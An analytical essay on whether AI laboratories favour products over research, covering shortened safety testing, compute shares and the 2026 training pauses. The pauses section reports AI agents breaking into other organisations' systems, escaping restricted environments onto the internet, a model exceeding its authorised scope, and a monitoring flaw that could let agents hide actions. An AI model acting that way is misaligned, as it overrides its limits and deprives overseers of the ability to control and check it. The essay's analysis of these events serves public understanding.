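People who complain that AI laboratories put products ahead of research usually mean one of three things: that competition shortens safety testing, that product work takes staff and computing power from research, or that the success of language models draws resources away from other approaches to AI. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could fund excellent research and still release the results after only a week of tests.

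### Safety testing in a race

Competition makes it more expensive for a company to delay a release for testing. Suppose another month of testing would avert $50 million of expected damage, of which the company would bear $10 million through lawsuits and lost customers. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the delay might cost the company $5 million, so it will test. If the rival is about to launch, the delay might cost $30 million, so the company will release without the extra testing. Most of that $30 million would be business lost to the rival, so the delay would cost the world far less than it would cost the company.

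Google's response to ChatGPT looks a lot like this. By 2021 it had a chatbot called LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly because it feared that false answers would damage its reputation. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. In those three months, the risk of waiting had changed much more than the technology had. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement for the announcement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

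The most direct evidence on testing time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can justify spending less time on tests that software can repeat overnight, but testers still need time to find unexpected failures, because automated tests cover only failures that somebody has already thought of.

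Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer, but the framework still allows it to lower its standards in response to a less careful competitor.

Outside review can arrive too late to affect a release. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published its review in May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months. Haste may not have caused the weakness in the argument, but a company that waited for the review would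 have had time to fix it.

The best argument for quick release is that some faults appear only in use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. This works for faults that a developer can correct after release, such as a chatbot flattering its users, but not for a model with downloadable weights or one that might help somebody start an epidemic.

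### Staff and computing power inside the laboratories

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, made the best-known accusation that pressure to release crowds out research when he resigned in May 2024. His team worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. According to The Decoder's summary of his posts, he wanted the company to put much more of its capacity into preparing for the next generations of models. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never got it.

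Leike was in a good position to know what his team received, and a broken promise about computing power is a more specific charge than a complaint about culture. But his complaint was about safety research, which OpenAI could have neglected while doing more research overall than ever.

Other safety researchers left too. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that only about 16 remained. Not every departure is evidence for Leike's view. Schulman, who like Leike went to Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to safety research.

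OpenAI had its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed reviewers. Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Since he was mostly moving people from other products to ChatGPT, the episode is better evidence of commercial pressure than of lost research.

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and development (R&D) and inference for its users, which is easier to measure than the company's priorities. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of press reports about OpenAI's spending. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and an earlier projection of R&D spending. Capacity is measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

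| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for R&D | About $5 billion | About $9 billion, projected |
| Computing for inference | $1.8 billion | Roughly as much as R&D |
| Share for R&D | About 74% | About half |
| Total capacity at year's end | 386,000 chips | 1.7 million chips |

The share of OpenAI's computing budget that went to R&D fell sharply, as critics would expect, because serving a billion users took a larger share. But the whole budget grew so much that the amount spent on R&D still rose by about 80%. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, so R&D spending would fall below its 2025 level only if its share dropped below 18%.

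These estimates are rough. The 2024 figures trace back to documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. OpenAI also spread $1 billion a year of research costs over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. The inference figure leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft spent as much on inference as OpenAI did, including that spending would lower R&D's share for 2024 to about 58%. The fall in 2025 would then look much smaller, at least if the 2025 figure still left out Microsoft's spending.

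A bigger difficulty is that "R&D" covers both the search for new ideas and preparation for the next release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. The shares for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, machine-written training data, unreleased models and basic research. The companies were therefore spending on more than producing the next product, but the rest includes experiments to decide how to train that product, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the money went to work with no product in view.

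Ilya Sutskever thinks the rivals of his company, Safe Superintelligence, have less money left for research than it seems. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion and sold nothing when he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that rivals need most of their enormous loans for inference and that many of their staff work on sales or product features. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

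The estimates support Patel on the totals. Sutskever's better answer was that OpenAI divides its money among many projects, whereas showing that a new idea works often takes little computing. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped build in 2012, trained on two graphics processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper whose experiments each used at most 64 processors. Sutskever was defending his own business plan, but he also gave the argument against it. He said that a laboratory that stays out of the market escapes the "rat race", but that the public learns far more from using a powerful AI than from reading an essay about one.

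Companies usually reply that revenue pays for research, but at OpenAI in 2024 it covered only part of the cost. The company took in about $3.7 billion and spent $1.8 billion on inference. That left $1.9 billion before salaries, or 38% of its R&D computing bill. Investors covered the difference, and they probably would not have done so without ChatGPT's success. The companies' argument is therefore stronger if it is about the prospect of revenue, which also explains why pressure to release can grow when a company is losing money.

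Commercial pressure can also push a company towards research. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a personal computer match the best ones within a year, so a company can't rely on one good model for long and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. This favours research that produces results quickly. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is probably why OpenAI didn't put more time and computation into training GPT-5, which used less computation than GPT-4.5. Longer projects still go ahead, though. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort.

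### Other approaches to AI

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and because its success had drawn nearly everyone into language models, which he considered an off-ramp from the road to general intelligence.

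Chollet wanted more work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns a few example inputs into the right outputs. It can learn from a single example, but the number of possible programs soon becomes unmanageable, so he proposed using neural networks to guide the search. He worried that hardly anyone would try, because researchers crowd into tests where someone has already made progress. He launched the ARC Prize with the businessman Mike Knoop to correct this. Entrants had to share their code, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

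Chollet offered no calculation for his estimate of five to ten years, and another of his figures undermines the idea that nobody was left to work on other approaches. He said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016. By that figure, even if 99% of today's researchers work on language models, the other 1% are ten times as many as the whole field had then. He may still be right that research has become less varied. Sutskever similarly complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas.

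OpenAI, which Chollet had blamed for stalling the field, soon produced an advance that impressed him. Patel told him in that interview that optimists expected laboratories to reward language models for reasoning that ended in correct answers, and to have this working within a couple of years. Chollet replied that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was the hard part. OpenAI released o1 three months later. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 had done so well on his puzzles, Chollet called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", in a statement that Willison reproduces.

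His complaint about secrecy has held up better. Knoop pointed out that OpenAI and Google had published papers on GPT-4 and Gemini with no technical detail, although open publication had produced the transformer. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding the detail. Chollet added that the large laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and published nothing, so others could not learn from their failures.

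But DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning models in January 2025, only four months after o1 appeared. Keeping methods secret makes other laboratories repeat work and waste some money, but secrecy would have to succeed many times to delay the field by five years.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides selling products. Sutskever, whose company had no product, told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn from so much less data than models do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's report by saying that the material could speed up other developers. A company would have withheld the same pages whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to win one.

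Yann LeCun's departure from Meta is the best example of a research programme losing priority within a company. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded, and others in product and infrastructure teams. It spared the new team building its next language models. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. He had long doubted that larger language models would reach human-level AI, so his reasons were scientific as well as institutional.

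His start-up, AMI Labs, builds world models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes others who have left frontier companies to pursue methods such as reinforcement learning without human-written training data. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to do this, and Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea to work on program synthesis.

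These departures support two opposite conclusions. Respected researchers felt they had to leave, which suggests that the large companies had little room for their ideas. But investors might not have given the researchers so much money if language models hadn't made AI look so profitable. The large companies have also kept working on other methods. Meta developed V-JEPA 2, a world model that let a robot move objects it had never seen, and in early 2025 Google DeepMind announced its own plans for world models.

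Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman in March 2026 betting that a new architecture will improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus took this as a retreat, but it may equally be a plan, since Altman suggested using AI to look for the new architecture. The years spent on language models will look much less like a detour if the models help researchers find their replacement.

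### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to release models quickly. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing a November stock-market listing that could be the largest ever, according to ETV Bharat. Both companies nevertheless stopped some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems or escaped restrictions.

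| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

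Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a finished product while asking investors for $30 billion is evidence against the view that companies always put release first. A cynic could answer that investors would mind another break-in more than a late model. That may well be true, but then commercial pressure favoured caution, contrary to the simple version of the complaint.

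The interruptions were short, however, and OpenAI did serious testing quickly before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents found ways onto the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its monitoring.

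On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes. By then, training had been running again for three weeks.

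Anthropic's pause also left most of its work unaffected. The company finished training two unreleased models, one between August and September and the other between September and October, according to the Indian Express. On 12 September, during this period, Dario Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's position was equally awkward. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same month, just as the company was explaining how AI had sped up its research. Both men may have been sincere, since someone in a race can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

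Anthropic kept its strongest models in-house, which counts against the idea that companies rush everything they have to market. But those are still language models, so the example doesn't rebut the complaint that other approaches get too few resources.

Releases have sped up since October. By Amar Ujala's count, the four largest developers released two major models a week in the six weeks to 18 November, up from fewer than one a week earlier in the year. Some of these may be releases the companies had delayed, so it is too early to say that the pauses had no effect.

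### Figures that would settle the matter

Competition has probably shortened testing, at least at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Product work has taken a growing share of OpenAI's computing power without reducing the amount left for R&D. Harm to other approaches is hardest to establish because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT. Better data would help answer all three questions.

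| Claim | Figures needed | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Competition shortens safety testing | Days between a finished model and its release, and serious faults found afterwards | Testing time stays the same when a rival launches |
| Product work displaces research | Staff time and computing power for projects with no product due within a year | The amounts hold steady or grow |
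| Language models starve other approaches | Researchers and money devoted to other methods, year by year | Both exceed their levels before ChatGPT |

Judging whether releases crowd out research requires knowing total research spending as well as its share of the budget, because spending can rise even as its share falls if the budget is growing fast. Counts of research activity are a poor substitute for spending totals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's charts show every category of its research activity rising in 2026, but agents that run experiments day and night would raise those counts even if the company had moved half its researchers to products.

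Stock-market listings may supply some of the spending figures. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had disclosed their R&D computing costs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The two researchers hope for similar data from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. A prospectus is unlikely to include how long anyone tested a model. Developers could add that to the system cards they already publish, along with the dates when testers first received the final version and when the company decided to release it.
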